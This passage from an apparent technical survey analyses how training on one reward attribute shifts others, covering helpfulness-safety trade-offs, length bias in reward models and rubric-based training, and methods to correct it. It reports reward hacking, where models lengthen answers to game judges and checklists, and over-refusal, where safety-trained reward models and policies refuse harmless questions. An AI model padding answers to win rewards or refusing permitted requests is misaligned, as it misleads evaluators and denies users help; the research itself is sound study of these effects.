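The covariance in the formula is calculated under the current policy, which changes with every step. At first, longer answers in the example are mostly more helpful. After 18 steps of 0.1 on helpfulness, about 97% of the responses are C or D. D is more helpful than C but shorter, so the covariance of helpfulness and length turns negative. The average length peaks at about 254 words and then falls towards 250. The reversal is small here but could be large with other numbers, so a side effect measured early in training may not predict later ones.

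This cannot happen when a prompt has only two possible answers. Lu and Jiang work through that case, calling the answers good and bad according to attribute $m$ and writing $p$ for the probability of the bad one:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)=p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{good}}-r_{\text{bad}})\,(s_{\text{good}}-s_{\text{bad}})$$

Training changes only $p$, so the sign stays the same. If the score favours the bad answer, the attribute falls at every step, fastest when the two answers are equally likely and then more slowly as the bad answer becomes more likely. The average over many prompts can still change sign, because the policy settles on an answer sooner for some prompts than for others. Lu and Jiang's remedy therefore measures the covariances and adjusts the weights throughout training.

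The law is less accurate for large steps. In the earlier example of funny and short answers, $\beta$ was 0.5, which corresponds to a single step of size 2. The law predicts that the share of short answers will rise by 13 percentage points, but it rises by 18. The total change over a long training run is the sum of many small changes, each with its own covariance.

Real training also differs from the idealized step. Common algorithms such as GRPO use clipping, which discards parts of an update that would change probabilities too much at once. Lu and Jiang prove that if the step is small and clipping removes little enough of the update, an objective that would have improved without clipping does not get worse. A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt can change the responses to another. The formula omits this effect because it treats each prompt separately.

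### Requesting a high label

Attributes can also move together without a reward. SteerLM, which takes target scores in the prompt, learns from labelled examples. In *HELPSTEER*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained a model on human ratings to predict a response's attributes, used it to label a collection of conversations, then fine-tuned a language model to write each response given the prompt and the labels.

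Suppose the only label in the request is a helpfulness of 4, the top of the scale. A model that has learned its training data perfectly will respond according to

$$p(y\mid x,\,h=4)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\;p(h=4\mid x,y)}{p(h=4\mid x)}$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is the distribution of responses in the data. In effect, the model draws from the responses with that label, so it also reproduces their usual length, tone and level of detail. If the four answers in the example were the training data, a request for a helpfulness of 3 would always return D, which is unsafe. Reward training moves towards D gradually, but a request for the label goes there at once.

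Correlations in the data give a rough idea of how much the other attributes will move. A linear regression predicts that a request for a helpfulness of 4 will change the average of attribute $a$ by

$$\Delta a=R\,\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_h}\,(4-\mu_h)$$

where $R$ is the correlation between $a$ and helpfulness, $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_h$ are their standard deviations, and $\mu_h$ is the average helpfulness. HelpSteer, the dataset from the 2023 paper, and its successor HelpSteer2 both have ratings from 0 to 4 for the same five attributes. The shifts in the table follow from their published means, standard deviations and correlations.

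| Attribute | HelpSteer: correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer: predicted shift | HelpSteer2: correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer2: predicted shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | +1.05 | 0.94 | +1.07 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | +0.61 | 0.50 | +0.29 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | +0.24 | 0.18 | +0.11 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | +0.29 | 0.06 | +0.04 |

A request for maximum helpfulness would raise verbosity by about 0.29 points in a model that had learned from HelpSteer, but by only 0.04 points with HelpSteer2. This difference comes entirely from the data. These figures are averages from a straight-line fit, which can be inaccurate near the ends of a scale. For HelpSteer2, for example, the fit predicts a correctness rating of 4.03, just above the highest possible rating.

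The gap between the two datasets is smaller when length is counted in characters. The same calculation gives about 103 extra characters for HelpSteer and 80 for HelpSteer2. However, this would lengthen the average HelpSteer response (497 characters) by about 21% and the average HelpSteer2 response (1,493 characters) by about 5%.

Wang and colleagues interpret the weaker correlation in HelpSteer2 as a sign that verbosity influenced the raters less, which they consider good for training reward models. But the datasets also differ in other ways. HelpSteer has one rating per response, and a single model wrote all the responses, many of them for business tasks such as summarizing a supplied document. For HelpSteer2, at least three people rated each response, several models and some human writers wrote the responses, and most prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. HelpSteer2's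 responses are also three times as long, and extra detail may add less to an answer that is already thorough. The correlations alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

A single weak correlation can also produce unequal leakage in the two directions, as Cho and colleagues observed with pairs of styles. In Open Assistant, a dataset that volunteers rated for quality, creativity and humour, humour and quality have a correlation of −0.10. By the same regression, asking for a quality of 4 lowers humour by 0.12 points, while asking for a humour of 4 lowers quality by 0.38. The second drop is larger because the average humour rating is only 0.72, so a humour of 4 is much further from a typical response than a quality of 4. Few responses are that funny, so the 0.38 figure is mostly extrapolation.

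The obvious remedy is to specify the other attributes as well. In their main tests, Wang and colleagues set the labels for creativity, humour and toxicity to 0 and the other six, including verbosity, to 4, so any extra detail was something they had requested. Setting labels doesn't help with attributes that have none, such as warmth. It also works less well for combinations that are rare in the data, perhaps very helpful but very terse responses, because the model has few examples to learn from.

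### Evidence that helpfulness and safety conflict

Many researchers describe a trade-off between helpfulness and safety, often called harmlessness. The usual explanation is that refusing is the easiest way to be safe but doesn't help. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) rated prompts and responses for harmfulness, and also rated the responses for relevance. When a model complied and its answer was more harmful than the prompt, the answer was usually highly relevant. The safe responses included generic refusals with low relevance.

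Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, measured the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness in responses by Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft. They used prompts from two human-preference datasets, HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF, and scored each response with a separate reward model for each attribute. The Spearman rank correlation between the two scores was −0.51 on HH-RLHF and −0.61 on SafeRLHF.

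Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF and, separately, in SafeRLHF. Each time, one attribute improved and the other got worse, but which one improved depended on the dataset. Training on HH-RLHF raised the model's helpfulness score from 0.47 to 1.35 and lowered its harmlessness score from −0.17 to −0.55. Training on SafeRLHF lowered helpfulness from 1.39 to 0.97 and raised harmlessness from −0.55 to −0.14.

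Similar evidence exists for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models before and after various combinations of safety and helpfulness training. Changes in safety and helpfulness had a linear correlation of about −0.88 ($R^2 = 0.77$). No trained model became both safe and helpful, even when trained for both. The study covers four source models, none close to the state of the art, and does not establish whether the cause was the training method, too little data or a real conflict between the goals.

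A negative correlation across reward models is weaker evidence of a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ranked the top ten reward models on their benchmark, *RMB*, by how well they judged each goal. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.57, which Zhou and colleagues took as a sign of a trade-off. But selecting the best models can create a negative correlation by itself, since a model that is weak on one goal needs to be strong on the other to make the list. Across all 19 models on the benchmark's leaderboard, accuracy at picking the more helpful of two responses has a correlation of about +0.70 with accuracy at picking the more harmless one.

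### Reward models trained on one goal or both

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness inside the reward model. They trained 54 reward models, based on six small language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness part, or both. Models trained on both parts often did worse on each task than models trained only for that task.

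However, some of the specialists' success came from a crude rule. One test, XSTest, includes requests that a model should refuse and harmless requests that it should answer. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the reward model scored the correct response higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Should refuse | Should answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7 | 5.8 | 52.2 |
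| Helpfulness only | 11.5 | 91.4 | 51.4 |
| Both | 86.1 | 63.9 | 75.0 |

The harmlessness models preferred a refusal almost regardless of the request, and the helpfulness models nearly always preferred an answer. Only the models trained on both could distinguish the two kinds of request reasonably well. But they were not reliable on another set of dangerous requests, where they preferred the refusal only 41.6% of the time, compared with 95.8% for the harmlessness models.

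If a developer used one of these harmlessness models as the reward, the covariance law predicts that the language model would become less helpful on ordinary questions too, because refusals would also score highest there. Refusing a harmless question makes nobody safer, so this leakage would come from what the reward model had learned from its labels.

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the neurons most active on each goal's data. The two goals' sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons chosen at random from the same layers. Switching off the shared neurons in the models trained on both goals lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one goal lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

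They then copied the activations of the shared neurons from each specialist into the combined model. The agreement score would be 1 if the two specialists' effects always went in the same direction and −1 if they were always opposed. On harmlessness tasks the score was −0.5, compared with 0.375 for random neurons, which suggests that the two goals make conflicting use of the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, compared with 0.09 for random neurons, so the evidence for a conflict there is slight.

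### Preference vectors that point the same way

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, found much less conflict. They used PKU-SafeRLHF, where people compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each attribute, they trained one copy of a model to prefer the better response and another, with the labels swapped, to prefer the worse one. Subtracting the second copy's parameters from the first's gives a preference vector:

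$$\phi_{\text{helpful}}=\theta_{\text{helpful}+}-\theta_{\text{helpful}-}$$

The subtraction also removes changes the two copies share, such as those that any further training would cause. Adding the vector to the original model's parameters should make the model more helpful, and a multiplier on the vector controls by how much.

The helpfulness and harmlessness vectors pointed in moderately similar directions in three models, with cosine similarities of 0.34 to 0.40 (1 means the same direction, 0 means right angles and −1 means opposite directions). Adding both vectors to Llama-3.2-3B raised its helpfulness score from 0.25 to 1.39 and its harmlessness score from −2.27 to 3.59. When Liang and colleagues varied the multipliers, they found little trade-off between the two attributes overall, but mild trade-offs on a finer grid.

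Helpfulness and harmlessness scores can both rise even as a model refuses more harmless questions, a loss that users would notice. Liang and colleagues repeated the procedure with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, instead of training directly on the comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness rose from 2.00 to 2.47 and harmlessness from 3.25 to 5.93. But GPT-4o also rated the model's answers to 817 harmless factual questions from 0 (no refusal) to 1 (complete refusal), and the average rating rose from 0.10 to 0.70.

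### How prompts and data could explain the difference

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing training on one attribute with training on both. Suppose helpfulness and safety scores have equal variance and a correlation of −0.61. Optimizing helpfulness alone then lowers safety. Optimizing an equally weighted sum raises both, because each score's covariance with the sum is proportional to $1-0.61$, which is positive. Liang and colleagues could therefore raise both scores even if the scores were negatively correlated across the model's responses. Such a correlation doesn't explain why strengthening one vector had so little effect on the other attribute.

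The mix of prompts may help explain that. Nearly every answer to a request for a recipe is safe, so the covariance of helpfulness and safety across those answers is about zero. For a dangerous request, suppose the model either refuses (helpfulness 0, safety 1) or complies (helpfulness 3, safety 0) with equal probability. The covariance is then −0.75. If a tenth of the prompts are dangerous, the average covariance per prompt is −0.075, and if half are, it is −0.375. The same model could therefore show a negligible trade-off on everyday prompts and a severe one on a safety benchmark.

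The covariance depends just as much on the definition of helpfulness. If raters consider a refusal that offers good alternatives just as helpful as compliance, both responses get a 3 and the covariance for the dangerous request is zero, even though the responses themselves haven't changed.

The correlations that Fu and colleagues reported have a further problem, because they combine responses to many prompts. A covariance calculated this way has two parts:

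$$\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(a,b\mid x)\big]+\mathrm{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[a\mid x],\,\mathbb{E}[b\mid x]\big)$$

The first part comes from differences between responses to the same prompt, and only this part appears in the covariance law. The second comes from differences between prompts, which training can't change. Wang and colleagues point out in discussing HelpSteer2 that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't affect the training of a reward model on pairwise comparisons. Such scores are therefore comparable only within a prompt. If Fu and colleagues' reward models are of this common type, some of the negative correlation could come from arbitrary differences between prompts. The HelpSteer correlations also combine prompts, although people gave those ratings on a fixed scale. A better test would sample several responses to each prompt and calculate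 the covariance separately for harmless, ambiguous and dangerous requests.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give evidence that the design of the reward also affects the trade-off. Earlier OpenAI models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues rewarded the response itself, multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. An unsafe response gets no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal can still get a high reward if it gives a reason and offers useful alternatives, because the helpfulness score includes this indirect help.

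Multiplying helpfulness by safety gives the four answers from the beginning rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 0, and changes the reward's covariance with safety from −0.375 to +0.1875. A step of 0.1 now raises the safe share from 0.75 to about 0.77. Helpfulness also rises, but only by 0.0125, a tenth as much as when it was the only goal.

Yuan and colleagues compared the new training with refusal training in two otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new training made responses safer on dual-use prompts, which have legitimate purposes but could also lead to harm, and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness improved substantially, but they averaged it only over safe responses. If the refusal-trained model more often gave detailed but unsafe answers to dual-use prompts, its average would exclude them, which could exaggerate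 the improvement.

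## Response length as a shared cause

Scores for two unrelated attributes can be correlated if both scores depend on a third property of the response. That property is often length, because many reward models and judges score longer responses higher regardless of quality (length bias). Training on one score then lengthens the responses, which raises the other score even though the attribute it is meant to measure has not improved.

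### A correlation from length alone

Suppose a reward model has one axis for warmth and one for accuracy. Let $q_1$ be a response's actual warmth, $q_2$ its actual accuracy and $L$ its length. All three are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each axis adds half the standardized length to the quality:

$$r_1=q_1+0.5L,\qquad r_2=q_2+0.5L$$

The variance of each score is $1+0.5^2=1.25$. The only term the two scores share is $0.5L$, so their covariance is $0.5^2=0.25$ and their correlation is

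$$\frac{0.25}{1.25}=0.2$$

By the covariance law, a small training step of size $\eta$ on the warmth score changes each average by $\eta$ times its covariance with $r_1$. Warmth rises by $\eta$, length by $0.5\eta$ and the accuracy score by $0.25\eta$, while accuracy itself stays the same. If the three quantities follow a normal distribution, these figures are exact for a step of any size. With $\beta=0.5$, for example, responses become one standard deviation longer and the accuracy score rises by 0.5. The only leakage is the extra length, but a developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that training for warmth had made the model more accurate.

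The problem gets worse when a developer averages many axes, because independent qualities partly cancel out in an average and a shared length term does not. In this example, length accounts for 20% of the variance of a single axis. In the average of five such axes, it accounts for 56%, because the qualities contribute a variance of 0.2 and length still contributes 0.25. A training step that raises each of the five qualities by 0.2 standard deviations also raises response length by 0.5 standard deviations.

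One check is to calculate the correlation only among responses of equal length. In this example it would fall from 0.2 to zero. The size of the length term varies in practice. In HelpSteer2, for instance, helpfulness ratings hardly depend on verbosity.

### Where length bias comes from

Human preferences are one source of length bias, although the bias in the labels can be small. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) compared response lengths in two datasets of human preferences. The preferred responses were on average 5% longer than the rejected ones in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues and 8% longer in a set of Reddit summaries. These differences are only about 0.05 and 0.2 standard deviations of length. But when Park and colleagues trained a small model, Pythia 2.8B, on this data, its answers were about twice as long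 as the ones it contained.

They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The policy defines its own implicit reward, which is a sum over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the response:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

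Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the trained policy's own responses. Park and colleagues conclude that the length bias appears when the implicit reward is applied to responses unlike its training data.

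Another reason is that when the policy writes the response itself, the expected value of each term in the sum is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the total tends to grow with the number of tokens. Some correlation with length would therefore appear even if the policy had learned nothing about length from the labels.

Length is also easy for training to exploit. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, count verbosity among the "survivor features", surface traits that still affect the score after a complicated preference has been reduced to a single number. Writing more is easier for a model than reasoning better, so training tends to increase length first.

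But longer answers often do contain more information. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) had models write step-by-step instructions for tasks such as glazing nuts in a slow cooker. A judge model then looked for critical failures, meaning faults serious enough to stop someone from achieving the goal. Common ones included skipped actions and missing times, quantities or temperatures, and correcting them usually takes extra words. In early experiments, however, the judge could also give a procedure a higher score after a wordier rewrite that was meant to add no information.

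### Checklists that reward presence

Checklists, or rubrics, are another source of length bias. A developer writes a list of weighted criteria for each prompt, a model checks which ones a response meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as three symptoms of a disease or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with checklists written by physicians, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. An extra sentence therefore has more ways to gain reward than to lose it.

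Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with such checklists, using GPT-OSS-120B to check the criteria. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate responses from before and after training, without seeing the checklists.

| Attribute | Before training | After training |
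|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same three judges also used the checklists to compare the responses. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the judges preferred the trained model's response with the checklist and the original model's response without it. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the three judges on 92% of the medical criteria, so poor checking cannot be the whole explanation. With a less accurate checker, GPT-4o-mini, overall quality fell more than twice as much.

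The lower correctness rating may reflect a larger number of claims rather than a larger share of false ones. The judges' instructions define the scale by the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two incorrect claims and a 3 for three or four, so a response with three times as many claims and the same error rate would get a lower rating. Consistent with this, responses that met more of the criteria that reward presence tended to contain more incorrect claims ($r=0.204$), but their error rate was no different ($r=-0.008$). Whether accuracy leaked depends on whether the developer cares about the number of errors or the error rate. The number can matter because a patient who reads the whole answer sees more false statements, even if each statement is as reliable as before.

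Mahmoud and colleagues calculated these correlations within each prompt, across the responses from eight successive versions of the model. Pooling the prompts would have hidden the relationship, because hard questions lead to both more errors and fewer satisfied criteria. Within prompts, length correlated with meeting the presence criteria (0.525) but almost not at all with meeting the criteria against errors and unwanted content (−0.005).

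Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these results are correlational and do not establish that the checklists caused the longer answers or the additional errors. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate across successive versions of a model, even if neither affects the other. The researchers also trained only one model per configuration. They suggest that changing the weights of the criteria or adding more penalties could identify the cause.

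On HealthBench questions, the same trained model's responses grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and its correctness rating also fell less, from 4.78 to 4.36. This is consistent with added length introducing errors, but the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

### What happens without a length reward

An experiment that changes only the length reward gives more direct evidence. Chang, Lo and colleagues trained models to write instructions, using the sum of three rewards: one for having no critical failure, one for the right format and one for length. The length reward is highest when the response is within 20% of a reference procedure's length and falls off exponentially outside that range. They also trained two models without the length reward, in runs they describe as preliminary. The scores are the percentage of procedures in which the judge found no critical failure.

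| Model | Score before training | With length reward | Without length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3 | 43.5 (98 tokens) | 54.4 (130 tokens) |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5 | 48.6 (97 tokens) | 67.0 (149 tokens) |

Removing the length reward raised both the score and the length. The larger model scored nearly the same as GPT-5, which got 68.0 on the same benchmark. Chang, Lo and colleagues interpret the additional gain as length gaming, and it would be surprising if an 8-billion-parameter model had really learned to write instructions as well as GPT-5.

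They also fitted a regression that can be used to estimate how much of the gain is associated with length. It was fitted to responses from seven models and predicts whether a procedure passes based on its topic, number of steps, number of listed resources and length relative to the reference. Each additional percentage point of relative length multiplied the odds of passing by about 1.015. Without the length reward, Qwen3-8B's responses grew from 100% to 153% of the reference length, which would multiply the odds by $1.015^{53}\approx2.2$. From a starting score of 48.6, that predicts about 67.6, close to the actual 67.0. For Qwen3-4B, the same calculation predicts about 55.7, and the actual score was 54.4.

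This calculation is rough because it applies one average relationship to every procedure. It suggests that nearly all of the additional gain is what this judge normally gives longer responses. It doesn't show how much of that comes from a preference for wordiness and how much from details a reader would need. People could find out by following the longer instructions, or by checking whether the added words supply missing steps and quantities.

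### Separate scores for correctness and verbosity

A reward model with several axes might avoid the problem by scoring length separately. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, tested this with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which has separate scores for correctness and verbosity. They prepared concise and detailed versions of correct and incorrect responses to the same prompts. Ideally, the correctness score would depend only on whether a response was correct, and the verbosity score only on whether it was concise or detailed. The four types of response would then form separate groups on a plot of the two scores.

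The correctness scores clearly separated good responses from bad ones only for safety prompts, where the good response is usually a refusal and the bad one gives harmful information. For mathematics and code, the scores of correct and incorrect responses overlapped heavily. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model has difficulty separating correctness from other factors here. However, an overlap can also occur because the model fails to detect errors in responses of any length, in which case the correctness scores could be too inaccurate to use even without length bias.

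Comparisons between styles show the bias more directly. Liu and colleagues prepared each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. They measured how often reward models preferred the correct response.

| Reward model | Correct response has the more elaborate style | Same style | Incorrect response has the more elaborate style |
|---|---|---|---|
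| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |

Nemotron's accuracy depended less on style than Skywork's, but it still fell by 15 percentage points when the incorrect response had the more elaborate style. These figures combine length and formatting, so length may not account for all of the fall. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, another reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer and 4.47 to a copy that incorrectly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the incorrect copy's score to 4.66.

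These reward models date from 2024 or earlier. Another reward model from 2024, ArmoRM, corrects for length by subtracting a verbosity term from its scores. The checklist study suggests that newer judges do not always favour length. Without a checklist, all three of its judges preferred the original model's much shorter responses on most prompts. But the judges had instructions to rate conciseness and a warning against long lists with errors, so the result may not apply to a judge with a more general prompt.

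### Rewards that favour short responses

Length can also link two attributes when a reward favours shorter responses. Lee and colleagues, who use a humour classifier common in alignment experiments as their humour reward, report that it scores brief, casual replies higher than long explanations. A model trained on this reward may write shorter answers whether or not they are funnier.

In the algebra above, changing the sign of the length term in one score changes the correlation from 0.2 to −0.2. If helpfulness is $q_1+0.5L$ and humour is $q_2-0.5L$, training on helpfulness lowers the humour score without making the responses any less funny. A user who moves the weight from one attribute to the other also changes the length. With weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on humour, the covariance of length with the combined score is

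$$0.5w-0.5(1-w)=w-0.5$$

Responses become longer when $w$ is above one half and shorter when it is below. At equal weights the two length terms cancel, so training favors neither longer nor shorter responses.

Lee and colleagues scored a model's responses for humour and helpfulness before any training on these rewards. The rank correlation between the two scores was −0.43 on prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and −0.35 on HH-RLHF. These correlations don't isolate the effect of length. If length had equally strong but opposite effects on the two scores, it would have to explain about 43% of the variance in each to produce the BeaverTails correlation alone. Jokes may also make an answer less helpful for reasons unrelated to length, and tone may affect the two reward models' scores differently.

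The instructions given to the trained model reinforce the connection. They describe humour partly as "keep it brief and casual" and helpfulness as a thorough response with details. A request for humour is therefore partly a request for a shorter answer, and the prompt has no option for a long, funny explanation.

Models can also prefer shorter or plainer text outside humour. In Liu and colleagues' test, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct picked the correct response 69.4% of the time when the incorrect one had the more elaborate style, but only 57.5% of the time when the correct one did. Developers therefore need to measure whether longer responses score higher or lower with each reward model.

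### Length-controlled evaluation

Length-controlled evaluation tries to estimate how responses would compare if they were equally long. The simplest way is to generate them at similar lengths, as Cho and colleagues did when they compared styled and neutral responses. Chang, Lo and colleagues fixed the number of steps, asked for one concise sentence per step and included examples with the desired level of detail. This brought the lengths much closer to those of the reference procedures, but longer responses still had an advantage even under these constraints (odds ratio 1.015).

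Another way is to adjust the results statistically. Suppose a judge compares steered responses with unsteered ones. A regression can model the probability $p$ that the steered response wins as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\theta+\gamma d$$

where $d$ is how much longer the steered response is, in standard deviations, and $\gamma$ is the effect of length on the verdict. Setting $d$ to zero gives the estimated win rate at equal length. If steered responses are one standard deviation longer and win 60% of the time, and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the log-odds fall from 0.405 to −0.095 and the adjusted win rate is 47.6%. The steered model's apparent advantage came from length.

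Correcting for response length can change how models rank. Park and colleagues observed in 2024 that the best open models on AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, matched strong proprietary models in overall win rate but were well behind after this correction.

The adjustment works in the warmth and accuracy example because subtracting $0.5L$ from the accuracy score leaves only accuracy. It goes wrong if longer answers are actually better. Suppose each standard deviation of length raises the score by 0.3 through real quality and by 0.5 through bias. Regressing the scores on length gives a total effect of 0.8, and the adjustment removes all of it, including the real improvement. The two effects can't be separated using the scores alone. Separating them requires a test that changes one without the other, such as padding a response without adding content, which would raise the score by the bias alone.

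The estimate also becomes unreliable if nearly all the steered responses are longer than the unsteered ones. In the checklist study, the average response almost tripled in length, so there may be few pairs of similar length to compare. The equal-length result would then depend heavily on the assumed shape of the length effect. Correcting for length does not adjust for other surface features, including the Markdown formatting in Liu and colleagues' test.

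Finally, length control changes how responses are compared but doesn't change their length. If asking for a warmer answer makes the response twice as long, a length-controlled score can show that accuracy is unchanged, but the user still has twice as much to read. The extra length is leakage if the user wanted only the tone to change, so an evaluation should report length as a separate attribute alongside any length-controlled score.

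## Taking length out of the reward

Developers can try to correct length bias in the reward so that training is less likely to change the length of responses. They can adjust a finished reward model's scores, train the reward model differently, or change the reward during reinforcement learning. Each approach has weakened the connection between length and reward in at least one test. There is much less evidence on how training a language model on the corrected reward affects confidence, accuracy and other attributes.

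### Subtracting a verbosity score

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 axes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network sets each axis's weight based on the prompt. The paper found that most of the axes correlated strongly with verbosity. Because the weights can't be negative, the combined score would have inherited this bias toward verbosity.

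They therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity axis from each axis $r_i$:

$$r_i'=r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}},\qquad\text{with }\lambda_i\text{ chosen so that }\;\mathrm{Corr}_{\mathcal D}(r_i',\,r_{\text{verbose}})=0$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the reference dataset UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot responses. Wang and colleagues use rank correlation. With linear correlation, $\lambda_i$ would be the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the verbosity score. For the earlier warmth score, $q_1+0.5L$, a verbosity axis equal to the length $L$ would give a $\lambda$ of 0.5 and remove the bias completely.

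But ArmoRM's verbosity axis predicts a rating rather than counting words. Suppose it equals $L$ plus an independent error $n$ with the same variance. The correlation is then zero at $\lambda = 0.5/2 = 0.25$, and the corrected score is $q_1+0.25L-0.25n$. This score is uncorrelated with the verbosity axis but keeps half of the length bias.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two prepared responses the higher score. A reward model about 40 times larger scored 89.3. ArmoRM therefore still ranked responses well after the correction, but RewardBench doesn't measure how a policy trained on the corrected score would write.

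### Separate heads and calibration after training

*ODIN* (2024) separates length from quality while the reward model is training. The model has two output layers, called heads, on a shared network. Training makes the length head's score correlate with length and the quality head's score uncorrelated with it, while making the sum of the two predict people's preferences. The length head can then account for preferences that depend on length. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only the quality head as the reward.

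A reward model's scores can be calibrated for length after training, using only the scores and the lengths of the responses. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) estimates the average score at each length from responses of similar length, then subtracts that average from each response's score. Because the estimate is local, it can capture a nonlinear relationship between length and score, such as when extra length raises the scores of short answers but not of long ones.

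Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this calibration on five reward models by having each choose the best of several responses to a prompt. With all AlpacaEval prompts pooled, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four newer models ended with negative correlations, three of them stronger than before calibration. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all five models ended with positive correlations, and the four newer models' were stronger than before.

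As with the covariance law, only the within-prompt correlation matters. The effects on quality were mixed. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and maths accuracy dropped by 3.6 percentage points with one reward model.

A different correction edits the reward model's activations. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compute a verbosity direction $p$, scaled to length one, from wordy and concise correct answers to the same maths questions, in the same way as a steering vector. They then remove the part of each activation $h$ that lies along it:

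$$h'=h-(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

When the five reward models chose among 64 responses per prompt, this cut the average strength of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on GSM8K. The length-controlled win rate improved with four of the five models, and average maths accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues built a new direction from similar prompts rather than reusing the one from the maths questions, so a developer may need new examples for each kind of task.

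### Rescaling the reward during training

The simplest correction during reinforcement learning subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each token. Removing the same number of tokens then raises the reward as much for a useless answer as for a good one. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, report that such penalties lowered the task reward at every strength they tried, because the model learned to be brief before it learned to answer well.

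Their alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), divides the reward by a factor that grows with length. It builds on GRPO, an algorithm that generates a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. For response $i$ in the group, the new reward is

$$\hat R_i=\frac{R_i}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

where $R_i$ is the original reward, $\ell_i$ the response's length, $\bar\ell$ the group's average length and $\alpha$ the strength of the correction. A response with zero reward gains nothing from being shorter. Dividing by the group's average also means that a question that needs long answers doesn't automatically incur a larger penalty.

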